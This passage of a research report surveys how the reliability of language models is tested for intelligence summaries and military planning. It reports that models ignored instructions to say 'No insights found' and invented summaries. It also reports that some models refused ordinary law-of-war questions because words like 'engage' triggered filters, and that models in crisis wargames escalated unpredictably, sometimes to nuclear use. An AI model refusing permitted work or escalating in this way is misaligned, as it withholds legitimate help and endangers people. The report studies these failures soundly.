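Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested how models handle missing information. For each of 250 sets of documents, they asked for a summary of a related topic that none of the documents discussed, and told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Models can also invent a single missing detail. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, had open-source models summarize an anonymised hospital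 report that did not give the patient's age, and one of them, Qwen2.5, gave his age as 45.

Evaluators can include an unreliable source to test whether the summary makes clear where each claim came from. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign* that the US broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard put questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian stories to chatbots and search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbots' performance is encouraging, but fact-checkers had probably already published rebuttals that a chatbot could find. If an evaluator writes a new false report for the test, there is no rebuttal to find, and the system must rely on the description of the report's source.

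A source can also be unsuitable as evidence even if nobody meant it to deceive. In one example from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini presented jokes from one of Radio France's satirical programmes as fact. An intelligence system could make a similar mistake with a message from a training exercise that was misfiled among real traffic.

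The list of required points should be short enough for a good summary to cover within the length limit. Das and colleagues allowed 1,000 characters. Gemma2 and LLaMA both left out the instruction to monitor the patient's liver, but not for lack of space, since their summaries used only 505 and 617 characters.

A model can draft a test's documents and claims, but a person has to check them. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built for the research organisation RAND. The models struggled to write complex claims, and the researchers had to correct much of the output.

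A test set full of traps is harder than ordinary work, so the evaluator should report an error rate for each difficulty and weight the rates by how often each difficulty occurs in operational use. Invented documents are also tidier than real ones, which makes the test easier, and reweighting cannot correct for this. Most evaluators will therefore want to include some real files, even though these require extra reading.

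### Hospital notes and letters

The most detailed public measurements come from medicine. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied notes based on transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly to compare instructions and ways of using GPT-4. Two doctors marked each of the 450 notes, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which is close to this report's definition of a severe error.

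The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences (1.47%), and 84 of these were major. They also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major.

Asgari and colleagues found that 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of the omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of individual errors, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. At the same rates per document, 500 intelligence summaries would contain about 93 major hallucinations and 318 major omissions. Staff who checked only what the summaries contain would miss the omissions, and therefore most of the major errors.

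Nearly a third of the hallucinations were negations, where the note reversed something from the consultation. In the *Marisol* case, "Inspectors opened two containers" would be an example. Including several negative statements in every test bundle is worthwhile, because dropping a single "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence that otherwise matches its source.

The number of errors depended heavily on how the researchers used the model. In one experiment, they had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with a version that wrote the note directly. That experiment produced over a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study. In another series of experiments, changes to the instructions cut major omissions from 61 to none.

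The 1.47% is therefore an average over several set-ups, some good and some bad. It seems to include one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes and another that started from deliberately flawed notes. The best results probably look better than they should, because the researchers kept revising the instructions and testing them on the same small set of consultations. Even without that problem, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate as high as one note in seven.

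All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was developing the product. They describe their best error rates as lower than those of human note-takers, but that claim relies partly on another study's count of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026) checked summaries against a list of required points instead of marking every sentence. GPT-4o summarized 30 Dutch discharge letters that doctors had adapted from real records, and 31 clinicians checked 33 items in each summary, such as the admission date. They marked 77.5% of the items as correct, 15.6% as missing information, 4.8% as containing irrelevant details and 3.1% as containing hallucinations. These figures total 101%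 because clinicians could give more than one reason for rejecting an item.

The hallucination rate was highest for medication, at 7.8%. Most of these errors were about whether a drug was new, stopped or unchanged, and the drug itself was usually right. One letter listed vitamin D on admission but did not mention it at discharge, and GPT-4o labeled it "unchanged". Some clinicians counted this as a hallucination and others did not. The same mistake would occur in an intelligence summary that described a radar site as "still active" when only the older of two reports mentioned the site.

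Agreement between the clinicians was low (a kappa of 0.22 on the content items), partly because the instructions to the model were ambiguous. The study also covers only 30 letters, though 31 people read each one. Deschepper regards the results as an upper bound on real performance because the adapted letters were cleaner than everyday ones. The clinicians rejected more than a fifth of the items, yet nearly 70% of the overall ratings were "good" or "very good". Asking analysts whether they like a system's summaries is therefore no substitute for checking the contents.

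### News answers

Answering a question about the news is closer to intelligence work in that the system has to find its own sources. In the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. Journalists judged 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% and at least a minor one in 81%.

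Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. This category includes answers that cited nothing and answers whose citations did not support them. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

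The type of question also mattered. 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. EBU notes that the assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and questions that required separating opinion from fact. Intelligence staffs spend much of their time on the same kinds of questions. Yet the assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full study.

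A 2026 test suggested something similar, but its evidence is weaker. The start-up Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. In 35% of answers on foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. Forum AI used its own model to grade the answers, so the 36% figure includes that model's grading mistakes.

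Forum AI also claims that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain errors. If this is right, reviewers who concentrate on weak-looking reports are checking the wrong ones.

### Many documents and long documents

Intelligence summaries usually draw on several documents. In 2024, Belem and colleagues gave five models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations and asked them to list what the documents said about a given topic. A sixth model, GPT-4o mini, compared each point in these summaries with an existing list of the facts in every document. On average, 20% to 45% of the points in news summaries matched nothing on the list, depending on the model and the number of documents. For conversations, the range was 52% to 75%.

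Much of what the researchers called hallucination was not invented. They examined more than 700 points by hand and found that most of the errors were off-topic, repetitive or too general to be useful. Counting the grader's "partly covered" verdicts differently could also change the conversation figures by about 30%. These figures are mainly of historical interest now, since all five models are more than two years old.

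Some of the patterns may still hold. Going from two documents to ten hardly changed the hallucination rate for most models, but the summaries covered fewer of the relevant facts. Errors were more common toward the end of a summary, so a grader who checks only the opening lines will underestimate the error rate. When the researchers asked only for facts that appeared in more than one document, the hallucination rate for news rose by about 10 percentage points. This is a problem for intelligence staffs because a careful analyst would ask for corroborated facts.

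*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested newer models on much longer documents. It used trap questions, which a model should decline to answer, and counted how often each model made up an answer. With about 32,000 tokens of text (very roughly 24,000 words), the best of 35 models, GLM 4.5, made up an answer 1.19% of the time. Only seven models stayed below 10%, and 17 made up answers to more than a quarter of the questions. Most did worse as the text got longer. At 128,000 tokens, five of the 26 models tested stayed below 10%. These were each model's best results across several temperature settings. Anyone can download and run the models named, so they are relevant to an agency with a closed network, but they may not represent the leading commercial systems.

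In the RAND test, the systems sorted claims about policy reports into six categories rather than writing summaries. The categories separated unsupported claims from partly inaccurate ones, for example. The systems chose the right category 48% to 54% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from random guessing among six equally common categories. This is a reason for caution about using the same models to check summaries, but it does not imply an error rate of about 50% for the summaries they write.

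### Whether the rates have fallen

The EBU study includes one comparison over time. In the BBC's set of AI answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in a study published in February 2025 to 37% a few months later. The comparison isn't exact because the BBC apparently switched to the free versions of the assistants for the second round, but that switch would be more likely to hide an improvement than to create one.

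The other repeated measurement is from programming. Models sometimes generate instructions to install software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five newer models did this, using the same unit as a study of 2024 models. The share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best 2024 model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. All five newer models did better than the average of the older commercial ones, so weaker models have improved, but the best rate is about the same. However, two of the five were small, cheap models, and inventing a package name is a different error from misreading a document.

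Nobody seems to have published results from the same human-scored summary test for both old and current models. GLM 4.5's 1.19% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 44% on undiscussed topics, because the two tests used different questions, documents and instructions. The best systems probably make fewer errors now than in 2024, but how many fewer is unknown. The strongest commercial models of 2026 don't appear in any public human-scored test of summaries.

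### Why the rates differ so widely

| Study | Task and sample | Models | Unit and scorer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes of mock consultations | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | Sentences, marked by doctors | 1.47% hallucinated, 3.45% of source sentences omitted |
| Deschepper | Summaries of 30 discharge letters | GPT-4o | Required items, marked by clinicians | 3.1% hallucinated, 15.6% with missing information |
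| EBU | 2,709 answers to news questions | Four free assistants, mid-2025 | Whole answers, marked by journalists | 45% with a significant problem, 20% with one of accuracy |
| The Straits Times | Forum AI's election questions | Four chatbots, 2026 | Whole answers, marked by a model | Nearly 36% with a factual error |
| Belem and colleagues | Summaries of 2 to 10 documents, 500 sets of each size | Five models from 2024 or earlier | Points in the summary, marked by a model | Up to 45% unmatched for news, 75% for conversations |
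| *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* | Trap questions on long documents | 35 models | Trap questions | 1.19% at best, over 25% for 17 models |
| Abdurahaman and colleagues | Sorting claims about policy reports | Baseline systems, 2026 or earlier | Claims, compared with an answer key | 46% to 52% in the wrong category |

Much of the spread in error rates comes from whether a study counts sentences or whole documents. Major hallucinations affected 0.65% of the sentences in the hospital notes, while 20% of the news answers had a significant accuracy problem. But a note had about 29 sentences, so by the earlier formula for independent errors, about 17% of notes would contain at least one major hallucination, close to the news figure. Counting whole documents in both studies can therefore nearly eliminate a thirtyfold gap, although the two groups of graders had different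 standards, so the similar rates don't show that the systems were equally reliable.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Of the five models in the package test, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package name but the lowest per response. It refused 31.5% of the requests, and each refusal counted as a response without an error. An intelligence staff comparing two suppliers should ask each for a separate refusal rate.

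The definition of an error matters about as much. Belem and colleagues counted an accurate but off-topic statement as a hallucination, whereas Deschepper put irrelevant details in a separate category. If Deschepper had reported a combined figure for everything wrong with an item, it would have been 22.5% instead of 3.1%.

Task difficulty explains most of the remaining differences between the results. The hospital systems received one transcript that contained everything they needed, while the news assistants had to search for sources and choose between them. Trap questions are designed to be hard. The model's date must matter too, but no two of these studies used the same task, so the table can't show how much.

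A staff planning to test summaries of single documents could reasonably start with a guess that 1% to 3% of claims will be hallucinated and that omissions will be several times as common. The published figures for requests that involve a search and conflicting sources vary too much to support even a guess. A pilot of 50 summaries of the staff's own material would be more informative than all seven studies.

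### Tests on intelligence work

Very little public evidence comes from intelligence or military analysis. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* summarizes a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, a student at the US Air Force's school for strategists. Keith had ChatGPT and DeepSeek identify what the parties to historical wars were fighting for, and compared their answers with a human research team's. ChatGPT matched the team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. Among other faults, the models did not give defence of territory its proper priority.

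These figures measure agreement with one team's judgement, and historians often disagree about war aims. The figures also need to be compared with a baseline. If half of the wars had been about defending territory, a program that always gave that answer would have matched the team in 50% of cases. Air University's summary gives neither the number of wars nor the mix of aims, so readers cannot tell how far the models beat such a program, or whether ChatGPT was really better than DeepSeek. The models had also almost certainly read about these wars in training, an advantage they would lack with new intelligence. Keith did the work as part of a wider study of Cold War simulations, including an automated wargame that RAND built in the 1980s, according to Air University's *Exercising Armageddon*. He concluded that decision-makers cannot blindly trust the models for high-level strategic analysis.

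The US intelligence agencies have their own research programme on these problems, called BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, released a draft description in October 2023. The programme aims to find ways to detect and reduce the models' weaknesses so that the agencies can "work resiliently with imperfect models" (IARPA 2023). One intended use is the rapid summarization of material in many languages (IARPA, *BENGAL*). IARPA's director, Rick Muller, later said that the agency had chosen the research teams and that one of their questions was to what extent hallucinations can occur (MeriTalk). No error rates from the programme seem to be public.

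There also appears to be no published test of an analyst agent, a system that searches for intelligence, reads it and writes a report in many steps with little supervision. The nearest evidence is the study of cyber investigations mentioned earlier, in which no model wrote an acceptable report on who was behind an attack.

No public test seems to measure how often a model misstates a mixture of intercepts and open sources, which is what the analyst in the ship case gave the model or let it find. None covers sources that an adversary has falsified to mislead an intelligence service, or counts severe omissions from summaries of several conflicting reports. None follows a claim from the first query to the finished intelligence report.

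Secrecy explains some of this, but it need not prevent testing. Bundles like the one about the *Marisol* contain no real intelligence, so an agency could let outside researchers test commercial models on them and publish the error rates. The agency would have to keep the bundles private so that they don't end up in training data.

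## Testing plans and courses of action

An evaluator who invents the documents for a summary test can list every fact they contain, but nobody can write an equivalent list of right answers for a plan. An evaluator can tell that the resupply plan described earlier is wrong, because it sent 40-tonne fuel trucks over a bridge with a 30-tonne limit. But the staff could correct it by sending the trucks along a longer southern road, using lighter trucks, or having engineers strengthen the bridge. Any of these might work, and two experienced officers might choose differently.

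A plan's outcome doesn't prove whether the plan was sound. A sound plan can fail because a truck breaks down in a narrow pass, and an enemy mistake can let a reckless one succeed. Commanders also carry out only one of the candidate plans, so nobody learns how the others would have gone. Evaluators therefore have to combine several substitutes for an answer key, each of which misses some errors.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it can miss |
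|---|---|---|
| Checks against hard limits | That a plan is impossible or forbidden | Bad plans that break no limit, and limits nobody entered |
| Blind scoring by experts | How a plan compares with those of competent officers | Small numerical errors, and good plans that look unfamiliar |
| Simulation | How often a plan works under stated assumptions | Whatever the assumptions get wrong |
| Repeated and reworded requests | Whether a plan's quality depends on luck or phrasing | Faults that occur every time |

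### Checking a plan against hard limits

The easiest test to run covers requirements that need no judgement, such as a truck's range or a delivery deadline. The evaluator has the system write each plan as a list of movements, with the unit, route, load and times in separate fields. A program then looks up the limits in the engineers' file and other trusted data and calculates whether each movement stays within them. If the system writes only prose, someone has to extract the movements first. A language model can do that, but it may change a number.

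Suppose the model's second attempt sends the trucks 310 km by the southern road at an average of 40 km/h, leaving at 22:00. All the figures are invented.

| Limit | In the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truck range of 500 km | 310 km | Pass |
| Six hours at the wheel per driver | 7 hours 45 minutes, one driver per truck | Fail |
| Arrival by 06:00 | 05:45 | Pass |
| No armed escort within 500 m of the hospital, under the rules of engagement | 700 m | Pass |

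A second driver in each truck would fix the failure. The arrival time passed but deserves more attention, because if the trucks average 38 km/h instead of 40, they arrive at 06:09 and the brigade gets its fuel late. The program should therefore record the margin as well as the result, and repeat the check with pessimistic values.

These checks catch only errors covered by the rules and data that people have entered. The US Air Force encountered this problem in 2025 during DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments on planning software. In the second experiment, seven teams had two weeks to build tools that recommend the best available weapon for each target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three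 in about 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that not all the tools' plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather, which a checker without weather data would have missed.

The Air Force's own account is more favourable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one fault must have caused at least two thirds of the invalid ones. Automated checks are good at catching such a fault because it recurs in the same form.

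They may also be the only practical way to check so many plans. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and an officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to find them.

### Rules that need judgement

A program can measure the distance to a hospital, but it can't easily judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on the relevant law with 519 three-option questions drawn from US military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. Johns and colleagues used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to turn passages into questions, and people checked the questions against the passages. The 20 models in their results had average scores between 81.1% and 95.4%,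 while guessing would give about 33%. Most were small or older models, partly because they wanted to test systems that could run on equipment in the field.

A score of 95% on these questions is weak evidence of how well a model plans. In one published example, an attack on a valuable target will probably kill 15 civilians. The first option prohibits any attack that harms civilians. The second allows the attack only if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. The third permits such attacks without restriction. Someone who had never studied the law of war could probably tell that the second is correct. A model drafting a plan has no options to choose from, so it has to notice that civilians are present, estimate how many the attack would harm, and decide whether that is too many.

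A plan may also involve many legal judgements. If a model is 95.4% accurate on each of 12 independent judgements, its chance of getting them all right is $0.954^{12}$, or about 57%. The models in the test were worse at weighing competing values and choosing an action than at identifying facts, which is a bad sign for planning. Johns and colleagues warn that the questions do not measure long-horizon planning or coordination over several steps.

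Qwen 3 Next 80B refused to answer nine questions on the exam, the most of any model. Some models apparently refused because ordinary military words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters. A buyer could reasonably use such an exam to reject models that don't know the rules or won't discuss them, then test the rest on actual plans.

### Blind scoring by experts

Experts can judge things that exams and programs can't, such as whether the enemy would expect the trucks on the southern road. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator gives the same request and documents to the system and to several officers, puts all the plans into one format, removes the names and drafting times, and shuffles the plans. The evaluator can also add a few plans with known flaws to check whether the experts notice the flaws. At least three experts should score each plan before they discuss it, because individual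 graders agreed poorly with one another even on written intelligence reports.

The experts should give separate scores for whether the plan can work, whether it achieves the objective, and what it risks. A fatal flaw, such as a route over a collapsed bridge, should fail the plan outright, because clear writing could make up for it if the scores were averaged. After scoring, the evaluator can ask the experts to guess which plans came from the machine. If they usually guess correctly, the blinding has failed, and the scores may partly reflect their opinion of machines.

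In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) compared three models with six officers. They took ten battle scenarios from a company that makes wargaming miniatures and removed the names, dates and places. The models and officers assessed both sides, proposed opening moves, adapted to a surprise such as a supply failure, and explained the result. Two coders who didn't know the source of each answer checked it against a list of 30 facts per scenario. The coders agreed well (kappa = 0.77).

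Doumanas and colleagues combined two measures into one score. Precision, $P$, is the share of a participant's statements that were correct, and recall, $R$, is the share of the listed facts that the participant mentioned. The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It is high only if both are high, so a participant can't do well by writing very little or by listing everything that might happen.

| Participant | F1 score |
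|---|---|
| Best officer, a captain | 0.893 |
| Two colonels, average | 0.879 |
| Two captains, average | 0.877 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.865 |
| Two second lieutenants, average | 0.848 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.806 |

Claude took about 56 seconds per scenario, and the lieutenants took about two hours and 40 minutes. The officers were better at judging terrain, while the best models traced more of the indirect consequences of each decision.

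The gap between the best officer and Claude is about ten of the 300 facts. With ten scenarios and six officers, a gap that size could easily be due to chance, and Doumanas and colleagues did no significance tests. All participants also named the right winner in every scenario, so that part of the test was too easy to distinguish between them.

The paper describes the scenarios as historical battles, but some never happened, such as a 1977 battle between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on the North German Plain. For such a scenario, the "facts" in the answer key can only come from the game's designers. Even for a real battle, comparing answers with the known course of events measures how well a participant explains the battle. A participant who thought of a better plan than the historical commander's would get no credit for it.

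The study could also have measured consistency, since each model ran every scenario five times, but the researchers scored only the fifth run. The paper says in one place that they chose the fifth run before the experiment, and in another that they chose it because it had the most complete and coherent reasoning. If the second explanation is right, the models' scores are too high. Every run began in a fresh session, so there was no reason to expect the fifth to be better than the first. The raw outputs are public, so somebody could still score the other four runs.

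### The Air Force's 97%

In the third DASH experiment, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, the evaluators scored complete courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human teams' plans. The human teams took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than one minute.

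This compares the best tool with the typical person, and selecting the best of several results exaggerates its quality. The Air Force has not published the number of plans, but if the 97% means 32 out of 33, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to nearly 100%. If six tools each wrote 33 plans and 90% of every tool's plans were truly viable, the chance that at least one tool scored 97% or better would still be about 60%.

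Trained staff don't normally produce unworkable plans more than half the time, so the human figure also needs explaining. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons, from an interview with the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them one hour for problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People also forgot parts of the roughly 20 pages of briefing material that everyone received. The company with the best tool, however, had cleaned up all the data and spreadsheets so that its software could use them.

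The comparison has some value because staff in a real war may well be tired, rushed and facing unfamiliar problems, but their data would rarely be so clean. The organisers also added weather effects by hand because the simulation could not fully include them, and weather had caused one of the known errors in the previous experiment. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can carry out.

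Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations in the third experiment, but TWZ's article on the second was titled *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Nobody can infer an upper limit on the third experiment's hallucination rate without knowing how many outputs the team checked and how closely. The published accounts also don't identify which tools used language models, who scored the plans, or whether the scorers knew who had written them. One participant told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, but the missing 20% could include a critical detail, such as the bridge in the fuel-truck example.

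### Simulation

A simulation lets an evaluator try one plan thousands of times. Suppose the convoy's average speed varies from night to night in a bell curve centred on 40 km/h, with a standard deviation of 2 km/h. The trucks have to average at least 38.75 km/h to arrive by 06:00, which happens on about 73% of the simulated nights. If the curve is centred on 38 km/h instead, the figure falls to about 35%. Simulating a million nights instead of a thousand would make either percentage more precise, but it would not help the evaluator determine which speed is correct.

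COA-GPT (2024) is an early system for drafting courses of action. According to Doumanas and colleagues, its developers, Goecks and Waytowich, gave a language model military doctrine, let people correct its plans, and tested them in StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game. COA-GPT did better than programs trained by trial and error in the game and came close to expert players. Goecks and Waytowich still considered human oversight essential because of hallucinations. A game can score a plan in minutes, but it has fixed rules and exact figures for every unit, and a real headquarters never has such exact figures.

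Armed forces have argued about mathematical models of combat for decades. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) quotes a 1988 US congressional publication on one of these models. The publication warned that no such model can predict the outcome of a real conflict. Leadership, morale and tactical skill affect the outcome, and nobody can quantify them.

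Gallitelli, an Italian army officer, also recalls that American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, and that units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors. Developers can create a similar problem by tuning a planning system to score well in one simulator. If the simulated enemy never attacks at night, the system will learn to move everything at night. A final test in a different simulator, or against human opponents who took no part in the tuning, could expose this flaw.

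Simulations are more useful for comparing plans than for predicting success. For example, if a plan that uses a southern road does better than the alternatives at every plausible travel speed, the staff can choose it without knowing the exact speed. If the ranking of the plans changes with the speed, the staff know they need a better estimate of it before deciding.

### Asking for the same plan again

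A model given the same problem several times may write different plans. The most obvious cause is random sampling of tokens, but some variation can remain at temperature zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute this remaining variation to the rounding effects described earlier, which depend on how the service groups requests and orders its calculations. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference that small can change the model's choice from "northern" to "southern" when the two words are almost equally likely.

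The wording of a request can also change the model's output. "Plan a fuel delivery to the brigade by 06:00" and "The brigade needs fuel by 06:00. Draft a plan" ask for the same thing, but the model calculates different probabilities for its first token. An evaluator can write five versions of each request and have an analyst confirm that they mean the same thing.

A useful way to compare the resulting plans is to extract the main decisions, such as route, departure time and load, and then check whether each plan works. Comparing them sentence by sentence would not help much, because two plans can share no sentences and still send the same trucks down the same road, or differ by one word that sends them over the weak bridge. Suppose that in ten runs the model chooses the southern road seven times, a ferry once and the weak bridge twice. If the road and the ferry both work, eight of the ten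 plans succeed. The variation that matters is between success and failure, since a commander may be glad to have two workable options.

*Pass^k*, which Rabanser and colleagues credit to Yao and others (2024), is the chance that all of $k$ runs succeed. If each run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, it equals $p^k$. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8 of $0.9^8$, or about 43%. The value of $k$ should match the intended use. For example, a staff that has the system rewrite its plan every three hours needs eight good plans in a row each day.

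Developers often quote a different measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. For the same system, pass@8 is $1 - 0.1^8$, or 99.999999%. That figure is relevant only if someone can reliably pick out the good plan.

Over a whole set of $T$ requests, with $p_t$ as the chance of success on request $t$, the formula is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

Two systems can have the same average success rate but very different patterns of failure. System A might succeed 90% of the time on every request, while system B always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the rest.

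| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 90% |
| Pass^4 | 66% | 90% |
| Pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

All of A's variance is within requests, and all of B's is between requests. The staff can therefore learn which requests B gets wrong and give those to an officer, but they can't do this with A because any request may fail.

To estimate pass^k from a test, an evaluator should not simply raise each request's observed success rate to the power $k$, since that gives too high an answer on average. If a request succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure:

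$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If nine of ten runs of a request succeed, there are 45 ways to choose eight of those runs, and nine of those ways leave out the failed run. The estimated chance that all eight runs succeed is therefore 9/45, or 20%, whereas $0.9^8$ would give 43%. An estimate from one request is very rough, so the evaluator averages over many requests.

Repeated runs can't reveal a fault that occurs in every run, such as one caused by a wrong bridge limit in the engineers' file.

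### Whether better models are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on consistency. They tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and defined 12 metrics for them.

| Dimension | Metrics |
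|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Success when tools fail; when data formats change; when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether it is higher for successes than for failures; a combined score |
| Safety | How often the agent obeys its rules; how serious the violations are |

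The score for consistent outcomes on one task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, four successes in five runs score 0.36, and an even split scores 0. Because the score doesn't distinguish consistent success from consistent failure, it should always appear next to the accuracy. The score for rewording is the accuracy on reworded instructions divided by the accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

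The current version of the study covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. An earlier version covered 14 and calculated outcome consistency incorrectly, which the researchers have corrected. They used 165 general research tasks, many of which need web browsing, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. Each model did every task five times under the same conditions, and also with five rewordings, with altered data formats and with deliberate tool failures.

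Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on the open-ended research tasks. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had already solved. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, especially on the research tasks.

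Newer models' confidence did match their success rates more closely, and they broke fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because good average behaviour could hide a rare disaster.

Better models would eliminate inconsistency if they reached 100% accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues agree, but no current model is close to that on realistic tasks. Their study used only one set of tools and instructions for each group of tasks, and none of the tasks was military. They also set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so agents at ordinary settings may be less consistent than these results suggest. Planning probably resembles the open-ended research tasks more than the customer-service ones, and reliability barely improved on the research tasks.

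In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement for testing. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. A planning staff has particular reason to follow the researchers' advice, because a model that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful to an officer who reviews every plan but would be dangerous if its plans became orders automatically.

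### Simulated crises

A commander might also ask a model whether to act at all. Researchers have tested such advice in simulated crises. The best-known experiments date from 2024, and Doumanas and colleagues summarize several of them. Shrivastava and others asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for free-text advice in a military wargame. The answers differed substantially even under identical conditions and changed with the wording of the request.

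Shrivastava and others measured the differences between answers with BERTScore, which represents the words of two texts as vectors and compares them. It can compare thousands of answers, but it may rate "strike the radar tonight" and "do not strike the radar tonight" as similar because they share nearly all their words. For a decision about using force, someone should also record what each answer recommends.

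Rivera and others had models play the leaders of countries in a turn-based simulation. All five models they tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and built up arms against one another. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons, and some runs escalated suddenly even though the scenario began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 escalated less than the others. The rare nuclear cases would barely change an average escalation score, so an evaluator has to report the worst runs separately.

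The behavior of a model playing a president in a text game may not show how it would advise a real one. The model was presumably trained on many novels and wargame reports in which crises end in war, and it may be continuing that kind of story. The researchers also choose the available actions, and if they include a nuclear strike, the model will sometimes choose it. A real staff would ask narrower questions and discuss the answers. The warnings about combat models apply here too, since nobody has a set of real nuclear crises to check the results against.

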